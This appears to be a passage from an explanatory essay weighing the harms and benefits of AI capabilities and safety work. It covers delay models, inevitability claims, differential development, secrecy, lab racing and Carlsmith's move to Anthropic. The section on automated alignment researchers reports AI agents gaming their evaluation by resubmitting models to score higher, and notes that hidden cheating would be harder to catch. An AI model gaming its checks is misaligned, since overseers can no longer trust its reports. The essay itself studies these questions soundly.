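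At the model's hazard rate of 8.3 per cent a month, those 1.2 hours add 0.00014 to the cumulative hazard. In the model, humanity has a 25 per cent chance of surviving the takeoff, and the added hazard lowers that chance by about 0.0035 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, this is about 280,000 expected deaths.

An earlier AGI could also save lives. About 8,700 people die of ordinary causes every 1.2 hours. If a successful AGI ended all such deaths, its arriving 1.2 hours earlier would save those people in the 25 per cent of cases in which humanity survives, for an expected gain of about 2,200 lives.

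The balance can move the other way without any change in her work. The table keeps the 1.2 hours fixed and varies the value of a month and the total chance of catastrophe.

| Value of a month | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from added risk | Expected lives saved by earlier cures | Net lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 75% | 280,000 | 2,200 | −277,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 38,000 | 8,300 | −30,000 |
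| 0.065% | 1% | 8,600 | 8,600 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,300 | 8,600 | +7,300 |

If the value is below 0.065 per cent, she saves more lives than she causes to be lost. The last row might describe a world in which AI is fairly safe and safety researchers would make little use of extra time.

**Treating a person like computing power is a crude assumption.** Gan's model includes only chips and the capability of AI models, with no human researchers. During such a takeoff, a person might contribute almost nothing, or might have an idea that every lab adopts.

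But a mistake about her productivity doesn't change whether her work does more harm than good. If she is a hundred times less productive than assumed, the 280,000 deaths become 2,800 and the 2,200 lives saved become 22. A good substitute for her would likewise shrink the harm and the benefit of earlier arrival together. Even a change of 1.2 hours matters a great deal when everyone alive is at stake, and whether it does good or harm depends on the premises about AGI and delay.

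How productive and replaceable she is does matter when she compares the change in timing with the job's other effects. In the first row, she would cancel the loss by raising the chance that AGI goes well by about one in 29,000. If the lab could replace nine-tenths of her contribution, and the 0.03 per cent figure does not already account for this, one in 290,000 would be enough. Expert 10's view that good work inside a company can easily outweigh one person's contribution to speed is therefore more plausible the more replaceable the researcher is. This still depends on her doing good work that her substitute would not have done.

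### Whether AGI will come on its own schedule

These calculations assume that people can change the date at all. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people have far less control over technology than they imagine. They think physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job. Barnett and Erdil are also the former Epoch AI researchers who debated whether agency is hard to build.

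Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

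They answer the objection that people do sometimes restrain technologies. They argue that the United States could nearly end nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else offered the same advantage. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades to bring any competitive benefit, whereas AI that could do any job would bring one quickly.

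Legal scholarship on patents offers some support. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley treats inventions that only one person was close to making as rare exceptions, often due to an accident or a mistake in an experiment. But famous inventions are a biased sample, because inventions with obvious rewards attract the most competitors.

New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together studies that sample research more broadly. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent for each project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results before publication, 2.9 per cent of protein structures were found independently by more than one team. If the chance of rediscovery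 were 2 to 3 per cent a year, an idea that its discoverer abandoned would be more likely than not to remain unpublished for 20 years.

The figures are different for ideas that people expect to be important. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it for 20 years is only 12 per cent. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the major discoveries of science don't depend on particular researchers but that the smaller ones do. So Barnett and colleagues are probably right that AGI, if it is possible, doesn't depend on any one person, though the route to it may.

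For comparison, the example of a researcher facing three possible dates for AGI assumed that half of any lead disappears every two years, which corresponds to a 29 per cent chance each year that someone else catches up. If that chance were 10 per cent, half the lead would last more than six years, and capabilities research done long before AGI would matter more than the example implied. But frontier AI is far more crowded than most of science, so even 29 per cent may be too low for an obvious goal such as cheaper training.

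The discoveries that others are least likely to make are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers who want a large effect to learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Someone who fears AGI could decide which capabilities insights to keep quiet about by asking whether anyone else is close to finding them.

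Drago rejects the inevitability argument more broadly. He notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, and that governments supported renewable energy before it could compete with coal. He also complains that the theory can't be tested, since its defenders can dismiss any example of a restrained technology by saying its advantage wasn't decisive. This is a fair complaint about the theory as a general law of history, but it is less damaging to the claim about AGI, because hardly anyone doubts that a machine able to do every job would give its owner a decisive advantage.

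A better reply is that even if AGI will come eventually, it matters when. Barnett and colleagues say that barriers can delay a technology, and that the choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. Their own example leaves considerable room for that choice, since GPT-4 appeared two years after there was first enough computing power for it. Two years is short in the history of technology, but about 124 million people die in that time. A two-year delay matters enormously if AGI would have saved them, or if two more years of safety research would have prevented a catastrophe.

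The article ends by inviting software engineers to join Mechanize and help accelerate the inevitable. Drago thinks this undermines the claim of inevitability, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen regardless. The invitation is consistent with that claim if the founders mean that the outcome is certain but its timing is not. But then they are asking engineers to make it happen sooner, and an engineer who thinks earlier AGI would be more dangerous has a reason to refuse.

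## Which kinds of AI research help and which harm

An engineer who decides against hastening AGI can still work on AI, because some research may reduce the risk more than it increases it by hastening AGI. Differential development is the policy of favouring such research, so that protective technology advances faster than dangerous technology. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call the AI equivalent "differential safety progress", meaning technical improvements that increase systems' safety more than they improve them in other ways.

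In Gan's takeoff scenario, each month sooner that AGI arrives adds about 6 per cent to the cumulative hazard. To offset this, a project that brings AGI forward by a month has to remove at least 6 per cent of the hazard, and one that brings it forward by a day has to remove 0.2 per cent. (This leaves out the people who die of ordinary causes in the meantime.) These percentages stay the same if the whole hazard is scaled down, because the amount that a month adds shrinks in proportion. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AGI is could therefore still agree about which projects are worth doing. The 6 per cent figure, like the scenario it comes from, is only an illustration.

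### Why the line is hard to draw

Differential development requires people to tell protective work from dangerous work. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks the distinction makes sense in the abstract but is often too fuzzy to guide a decision. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and research on how models cope with unfamiliar situations can each make AI more capable as well as safer. The boundary also changes over time. Expert 8 points out that many people now see aligning existing deep learning models as a promising long-term approach to safety, though it was a fringe approach several years earlier.

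Expert 2 thinks a complete solution to alignment will include parts closely tied to capabilities. If so, safety researchers who work only on the topics least tied to capabilities will leave some of the problem unsolved.

Even a pure gain in safety can do harm. Expert 8 notes that it may hide evidence of a deeper problem or encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to build something dangerous.

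### Training from human feedback

The history of training from human feedback shows how hard it is to tell whether a project helped or harmed, even afterwards. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

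Christiano defended this work in early 2023. He argued that researchers need to implement simple solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery. He thought the commercial effect had been small so far because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted feedback training anyway once it mattered to them. His "wild guess" was that his work on feedback and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

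One critic replied that feedback training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. The critic also said that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this figure unreasonable until the critic explained that it was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He was then willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which he thought might bring AGI forward by a week or two.

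Christiano and the critic still disagreed about the release of ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano estimated that it had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic said eight to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was going more directly towards AGI than most AI investment.

They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to feedback training. Christiano gave more weight to the free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. The critic argued that a chatbot without feedback training wasn't a viable product, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no such training and was hostile to users. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing badly.

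At Gan's exchange rate, feedback training would have needed to remove roughly 1 per cent of the hazard to make up for losing a few days, and about 22 per cent to make up for losing 16 weeks. Both figures are probably too high, because the rate applies to time lost during a takeoff. Christiano noted that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm.

But he conceded that the benefit was smaller than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for companies to develop feedback training.

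Another critic argued that if companies would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. This is too simple, because developing a method earlier is itself an effect, and the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. But the argument does show that a researcher can't take full credit for a method's safety benefits while excusing the acceleration on the grounds that someone else would have invented it.

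### Six questions about a project

Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, and suggests asking six questions instead. The table applies them to three jobs, with illustrative answers that are not Expert 6's own.

| Question | Making large models cheaper to train, at a lab | Interpretability research that also improves models | Software that finds tumours in scans |
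|---|---|---|---|
| Does it remove a bottleneck to AGI? | Yes, directly | Sometimes, if it reveals how to build a better model | Hardly at all |
| Does it lead others to invest more? | Yes, if rivals learn of the savings | A little, though it may also attract people to safety | A little, by showing that AI is useful |
| Does it make progress near AGI less abrupt? | Probably not, since labs can spend as much as before and get more for it | Little effect | Little effect |
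| Does it change the risk of misaligned AI? | Probably raises it, by giving models a better understanding of the world | Lowers it, if people can detect hidden goals | Little effect |
| Does it help safety research? | Somewhat, by making strong models cheaper to study | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Who learns the results? | The lab at first, then probably its rivals | Often everyone | Often everyone, with little danger |

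The **training-efficiency job** rates poorly. Expert 6 advises against work on AGI bottlenecks unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, even if the researcher would learn a lot from it. The job would do less harm if the method suited only today's hardware, or if other people were already doing much the same work.

This job also differs from feedback training on the question about misalignment. Expert 6 argues that aligning an existing language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, which many people consider a main source of the danger.

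For **interpretability**, Expert 6 advises discussing the project with others first and, in most cases, going ahead. A single project that isn't trying to speed up AGI probably adds very little to the many that are. At Gan's rate, a result that brings AGI forward by an hour needs to remove only about one part in 12,000 of the hazard to break even. The greater worry is that an unusually good tool could show how a large model plans, and any lab that used it might learn how to make its models plan better.

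The value of the **medical job** depends mostly on the patients it helps and on what the researcher learns. But if the team finds it needs a better general-purpose model and starts working on training methods, it is in effect doing the first job. A model that designs proteins or viruses would also need more caution, since someone could use it to make a weapon. Expert 6 tells students not to worry, because most student projects hardly matter, and to choose the ones that teach them most.

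The six questions are not weighted. Expert 6 thinks published work on AGI bottlenecks is probably harmful on balance, but says this depends on difficult judgements, such as how much experiments with real models contribute to alignment compared with theory.

### Keeping results private

A researcher usually has most control over the last of the six answers, and keeping a result private is a smaller sacrifice than giving up the job. Rob Bensinger set out the case for secrecy in an essay based on notes from Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares would like everyone to pause capabilities work until people understand alignment better. He asks researchers who won't pause to at least stop publishing that work, including results that reveal only that something is possible. A private discovery still brings AGI closer, because information leaks, but perhaps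 by much less than a published one. Soares thinks each person who holds back does some good even if nobody else follows.

Expert 5 puts it more bluntly: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The terms come from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. A researcher who publishes an advance gets the prestige, while everyone shares the loss of time. Expert 5 advises people to work only for companies that won't push the frontier of capabilities, and ideally to get a clear statement that the company's research will always be closed.

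Expert 3 doubts that most promises of secrecy will last. Labs that say they will keep their work secret when it matters tend to publish enough clues for others to follow, sometimes arguing that they couldn't otherwise hire the best people. Secrecy also doesn't help if the team can't tell when its own system is unsafe.

The case for openness is that safety researchers work faster when they share what they know, and that people outside the labs can't study or check what the labs keep secret. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic can't check the redacted parts. These are good reasons to publish safety methods and evidence of danger, but weaker reasons to publish ways to train stronger models.

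Results that help both safety and capabilities are harder to judge. Publication may spread their benefits unevenly, because a rival will adopt anything that saves money but may ignore a safety measure that costs money. One compromise is to keep a capabilities insight private until someone else publishes it, and only then publish the safety work that depends on it.

How well secrecy works depends on how quickly others rediscover the insight. If they take a few months, secrecy hardly delays the safety work, but it doesn't gain much time either. If nobody else is close to finding it, secrecy could delay both the advance and the safety work for decades. The researcher then has to decide whether slowing the advance is worth delaying the safety work, which is again a trade-off between speed and safety.

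### Safety research inside frontier labs

Some critics think people who want to reduce AI risk shouldn't do even safety research at a frontier lab. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that such work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation. He thinks safety researchers can't catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help the company turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.

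In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, for example by making engineered pathogens and new weapons easier to create. Controllable AI would still provide that power. Customers also want AI they can control, so the market supplies this kind of safety, and supplying it speeds up the development of more dangerous systems.

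Defenders of safety jobs reply that far less money goes to AI safety than to AI as a whole. One of them put yearly investment in AI at more than $600 billion and spending on AI safety at less than $0.2 billion. On these rough figures, adding the same sum to each would increase safety spending by a percentage 3,000 times as large as the increase in AI investment. So even if safety research sped up capabilities as much per dollar as ordinary investment does, it could still shift the balance towards safety.

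That is a strong reply if safety research works. It doesn't refute Remmelt's claim that the research can't catch up, because multiplying the research's benefit by 3,000 makes no difference if the benefit is zero. Nor does it refute Nielsen's argument if the research only makes AI more controllable. Nielsen's argument is much weaker against safety work that customers wouldn't pay for, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

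Defenders also say that if people who worry about AI stay away, less worried people will take the jobs, and nobody inside will argue for caution. But worried people who join a lab may become less worried before they have any influence there. Expert 1 has noticed that people at capabilities labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that this is partly due to motivated reasoning and social pressure. Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn and came to think the risk was overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 4 therefore advises lab employees to keep friends who worry about the risk, and Expert 1 would be most excited by alignment researchers who spend time both inside and outside the labs.

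### Measuring the overlap

Experiments can partly answer whether safety work can be separated from capabilities. Ren and colleagues tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They combined 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. They calculated how closely the ranking of 26 chat models on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score worse on that benchmark.

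| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
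| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −67% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks are hardly distinct from them. A lab could raise its scores on those four benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Sycophancy is a better target for differential development because it got worse as models became more capable.

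These correlations are measured across different models, so they don't show what happens when a researcher fixes a fault in one of them. A safety method might improve a model's truthfulness without making it better at anything else, even though larger models are usually more truthful.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that is closer to the right one. Agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its safety scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's score on general knowledge,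 mathematics or following instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers can therefore correct at least some alignment failures without making a model much worse at other things.

This is only half of what differential development needs, however, because the capability check excluded methods that made a model less capable but would have allowed those that made it more capable. The check also couldn't measure commercial value. As Remmelt and Nielsen would point out, a model that resists tricks and admits when it's unsure is easier to sell, even if it's no better at mathematics.

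Anthropic has also published the agents' software so that others can align their own models. This is another safety project with an obvious use in capabilities research, since someone could presumably replace the safety tests with capability tests and use the software to build stronger models. Publication probably does little harm, though, because a frontier lab could easily write its own version.

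The study also suggests which safety researchers will be hardest to replace. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, since the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from also didn't improve their results.

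In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Neither test included faults that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

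The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might be more difficult to catch.

The study was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Capabilities are easier to test, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities even if AI speeds up research on both. Someone who wants safety to catch up with capabilities could probably do more by finding ways to measure these slow-to-appear failures than by repairing the ones that agents can already fix.

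## Whether it matters that others would build it anyway

Many people at frontier labs agree that building superintelligence now would be dangerous. They defend their work by saying that someone else would build it anyway, and probably with less care. Replaceability concerns who would fill one post, whereas this argument concerns which company would reach AGI. It needs four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not this lab takes part.
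2. The world is safer if a careful developer builds it than if a careless one does.
3. This lab is more careful than its rivals.
4. The lab's presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit of its care.

Suppose AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless lab builds it and 20 per cent if a careful one does. (These figures are invented.) If the careful lab enters the race and has a one in three chance of winning, it lowers the total risk by about 3.3 percentage points. But another competitor also gives everyone a reason to hurry. In general, entering the race makes the world safer only if

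p(r − c) > d,

where *p* is the careful lab's chance of winning, *r* and *c* are the risks from a careless and a careful winner, and *d* is the risk that the faster race adds.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explained why he was joining Anthropic, where he would help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave.

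He sees a double-digit chance that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and he thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows is to get lucky, or to have AI systems solve the safety problem quickly, even though those systems may be faulty or working against their developers.

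Carlsmith also rejects the usual case for going ahead, which is that the medical and economic benefits justify the present risk. He thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably serve even a selfish person better. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence now rest on the possibility that someone else will build it instead.

He still considers Anthropic net positive in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, set an example for the industry, give governments credible warnings, and argue for regulation or a pause. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

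Carlsmith acknowledges that this thought experiment could mislead, because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and many of them might be making governments, non-profits or other labs more careful. He is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly damage its business. This is a large qualification, because leaving the race or supporting a strict limit on development could cause such damage.

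Carlsmith's decision depends only partly on his verdict about the company. He thinks an employee can do good at a company that does harm, and that several safety researchers he knows are doing so. A person hired to make models safer can therefore rely on a weaker version of the "others would build it anyway" argument than a person hired to make them more capable, whose main contribution is to speed up the lab.

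### Objections to his reasoning

One commenter said that Carlsmith's post reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic but reaches the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighs the objections differently. The first commenter's better point was that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of opposing the company by working as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty that would restrain every lab.

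Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he thinks people should also be learning how to make AI safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that work. He adds that staff inside a lab can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. These are reasonable answers to the claim that everyone should work from outside. They don't show that he personally would achieve more inside, and he chose not to publish his comparison with the other jobs he could have done.

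Someone asked in another comment when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and whether investors would replace its chief executive, Dario Amodei, if he tried to do so. According to a reply, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, so investors alone could not remove him. But a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers first.

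Commercial pressure has probably grown since then. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

Other critics tell engineers to stay away altogether and deny that a lab's care makes enough difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes very little, because they consider disaster nearly certain whoever builds superintelligence. If a careful lab faces a 98 per cent risk of disaster and a careless one 99 per cent, a one in three chance that the careful lab wins lowers the overall risk by only a third of a percentage point. Even a slightly faster race could cancel that reduction.

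Even if the careful lab wins, a rival may finish a few months later and release something dangerous, unless the first lab's AI helps to prevent it. A rival could also steal the leader's work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

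Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all defended their companies as a safer alternative to someone else's. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, shows how such beliefs can speed up a race. In the model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. Working AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*, and a failure costs both sides *D*. If each side has its own estimate π of the chance that an AGI is safe, the advantage of going first is

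π_self · V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, and a lab thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 40 per cent chance. The expected loss from catastrophe is 5 if the lab deploys and 6 if its rival does. This difference of 1 equals the cost of deployment, so the lab has no reason to hold back even if its AGI is worth nothing to it. If the lab thought both systems had a 50 per cent chance of being safe, it would wait until AGI was worth at least 2.

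The more a lab fears catastrophe, the larger this premium becomes. The most worried developers can therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. If two rival labs both reason this way, both will hurry, even though at least one must be wrong to think it is the safer one.

An outsider needs better evidence than a lab's opinion of itself. The evidence Carlsmith lists about Anthropic is mixed. He thinks the company took costly steps in the past to avoid pushing the frontier, but some early investors seem to have come away believing that it had promised not to push it. Critics also accuse it of weakening its safety policy, and it once had secret agreements, since abandoned, that stopped former staff from criticising it.

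In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the belief that a less careful rival would take over if Anthropic paused. But it also makes Anthropic's caution depend partly on its rivals, and the policy is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

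### What competition does to the pace

The racing model in Gan's paper estimates how much competition speeds up development by adding rivals to the takeoff model behind Gan's value of a month. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs.

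Competition speeds up the labs for two reasons. Each lab considers only its own loss from a catastrophe, although its speed endangers the others too. Each also gains if it gets ahead, whereas the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change in who wins. As a result, a lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is now the prize's share of the industry's value, which Gan sets at half. For three labs, the sum is 0.75 per cent plus 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. If one rule delays all the labs, no lab's odds change, and the labs should jointly accept any month of delay that removes at least 0.25 per cent.

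| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One of three labs follows that rule alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |

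If AGI could end ordinary deaths, the extra 51 months under a common rule would mean that about 265 million people die who could have been saved. But lowering the chance of extinction by 69 percentage points would save about 5.5 billion lives in expectation.

The first two rows bear directly on whether a careful lab should enter the race. In the model, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. Suppose the newcomer is so careful that its own systems add no danger at all. If the other two still race at the three-lab pace, the hazard from their systems alone leaves a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. To bring the risk back to 53 per cent, the newcomer would also have to make its rivals' systems about 18 per cent less hazardous, perhaps by sharing its safety research. (This calculation uses Gan's figures but is not Gan's.)

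An engineer deciding whether to help a careful lab that already exists faces a narrower comparison. Starting from equal odds, a month's head start raises the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, but it also reduces humanity's chance of surviving the takeoff by about 2.7 per cent of its previous value. On these figures, speeding up the careful lab is worthwhile only if a rival's victory would lead to a future less than about a fifth as good as the careful lab's would. If the careful lab's systems are half as dangerous as its rivals', that threshold rises to a little under half.

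The last row of the table is evidence against another common defence, that a lab would achieve nothing by stopping. **One lab's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would, but that is still 18 percentage points.** Part of this reduction comes from removing nearly all the danger from that lab's own systems, and part from rivals slowing down once they have less competition. But if the prize is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway, rivals speed up when one lab cuts back slightly.

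### How far to trust the racing model

These results do not prove that labs are racing. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice. At that value, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This is how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but nobody has measured how strong it actually is.

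No value of κ works if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, though the question covered all future AI advances, not just a full-speed takeoff. Someone who puts the risk from even a full-speed takeoff at 5 per cent can't rely on Gan's numbers.

The direction of the result is more robust. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 4 per cent. In that case, competition for the prize matters less, and the labs' disregard for one another's losses matters more. If takeoff would otherwise last 36 months, a common rule would still stretch it to 84.

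Gan also makes each lab choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so a lab can't respond to a rival's breakthrough or a near-disaster. Safety research stays at 5 per cent of computing power, and revenue from customers during the takeoff doesn't count. The common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else.

### Publishing everything

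Gan's most surprising result is that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capabilities finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, so they would not compete for the prize. Each lab's discoveries would also advance all the others, so every lab would have to consider the full danger of their combined research.

This is compatible with Expert 5's advice to keep capabilities research closed, because the two claims concern different situations. Expert 5 considers a researcher who publishes an advance while the race continues, whereas Gan considers what happens when no lab can keep an advance to itself, so none can profit by being first.

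Real publication would fall well short of universal openness. A delay of a few months would give the discoverer a head start, and labs could hide their best results. Findings published by American labs would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. An engineer who releases one training method today can't count on any of the benefits of universal openness.

### Whether fear can stop a race

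Both Gan and Tan begin with a race already under way. In Tan's basic model, the two sides are equally safe, and the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player deploys first or second. It therefore drops out of the comparison. A player goes first whenever

πV > I,

however large the catastrophe *D* might be. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where holding back can preserve peace. In the AGI race he describes, holding back protects nobody because the other side deploys instead.

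That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. The players choose between going first and second, so the model has no outcome in which both wait. It is a good description of the last days of a race between rivals who can't trust each other, but it isn't evidence that others will build AGI, because that is one of its assumptions.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice that Tan leaves out. Each of two states can race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe and accept a lower chance of winning. The benefit of a safe win is 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is *C*. If the states are equally capable, the formulas give these thresholds.

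| Conditions | Pausing is better if the rival also pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and small advantages usually decide the race | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the outcome is more uncertain | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, and small advantages usually decide | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

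In the first row, a state should pause whatever its rival does if it considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as a safe win is good. If it considers the catastrophe five times as bad, it should pause only if it expects its rival to pause. Two states in that second position could remain at peace or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other, so the belief that others will build superintelligence anyway can be self-fulfilling.

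Self-interest doesn't always favour a pause, even when the danger is serious. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races because it sees its only chance to catch up. The model also assumes that a pause makes the winner's system completely safe. If safety research achieves less than that, pausing becomes less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see losing control of AI as more damaging. They point to public statements by researchers, new government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which ran that poll and campaigns for a ban. The evidence is also indirect, because concern doesn't always change policy. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development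 in 2024 and 2025, even as the warnings increased.

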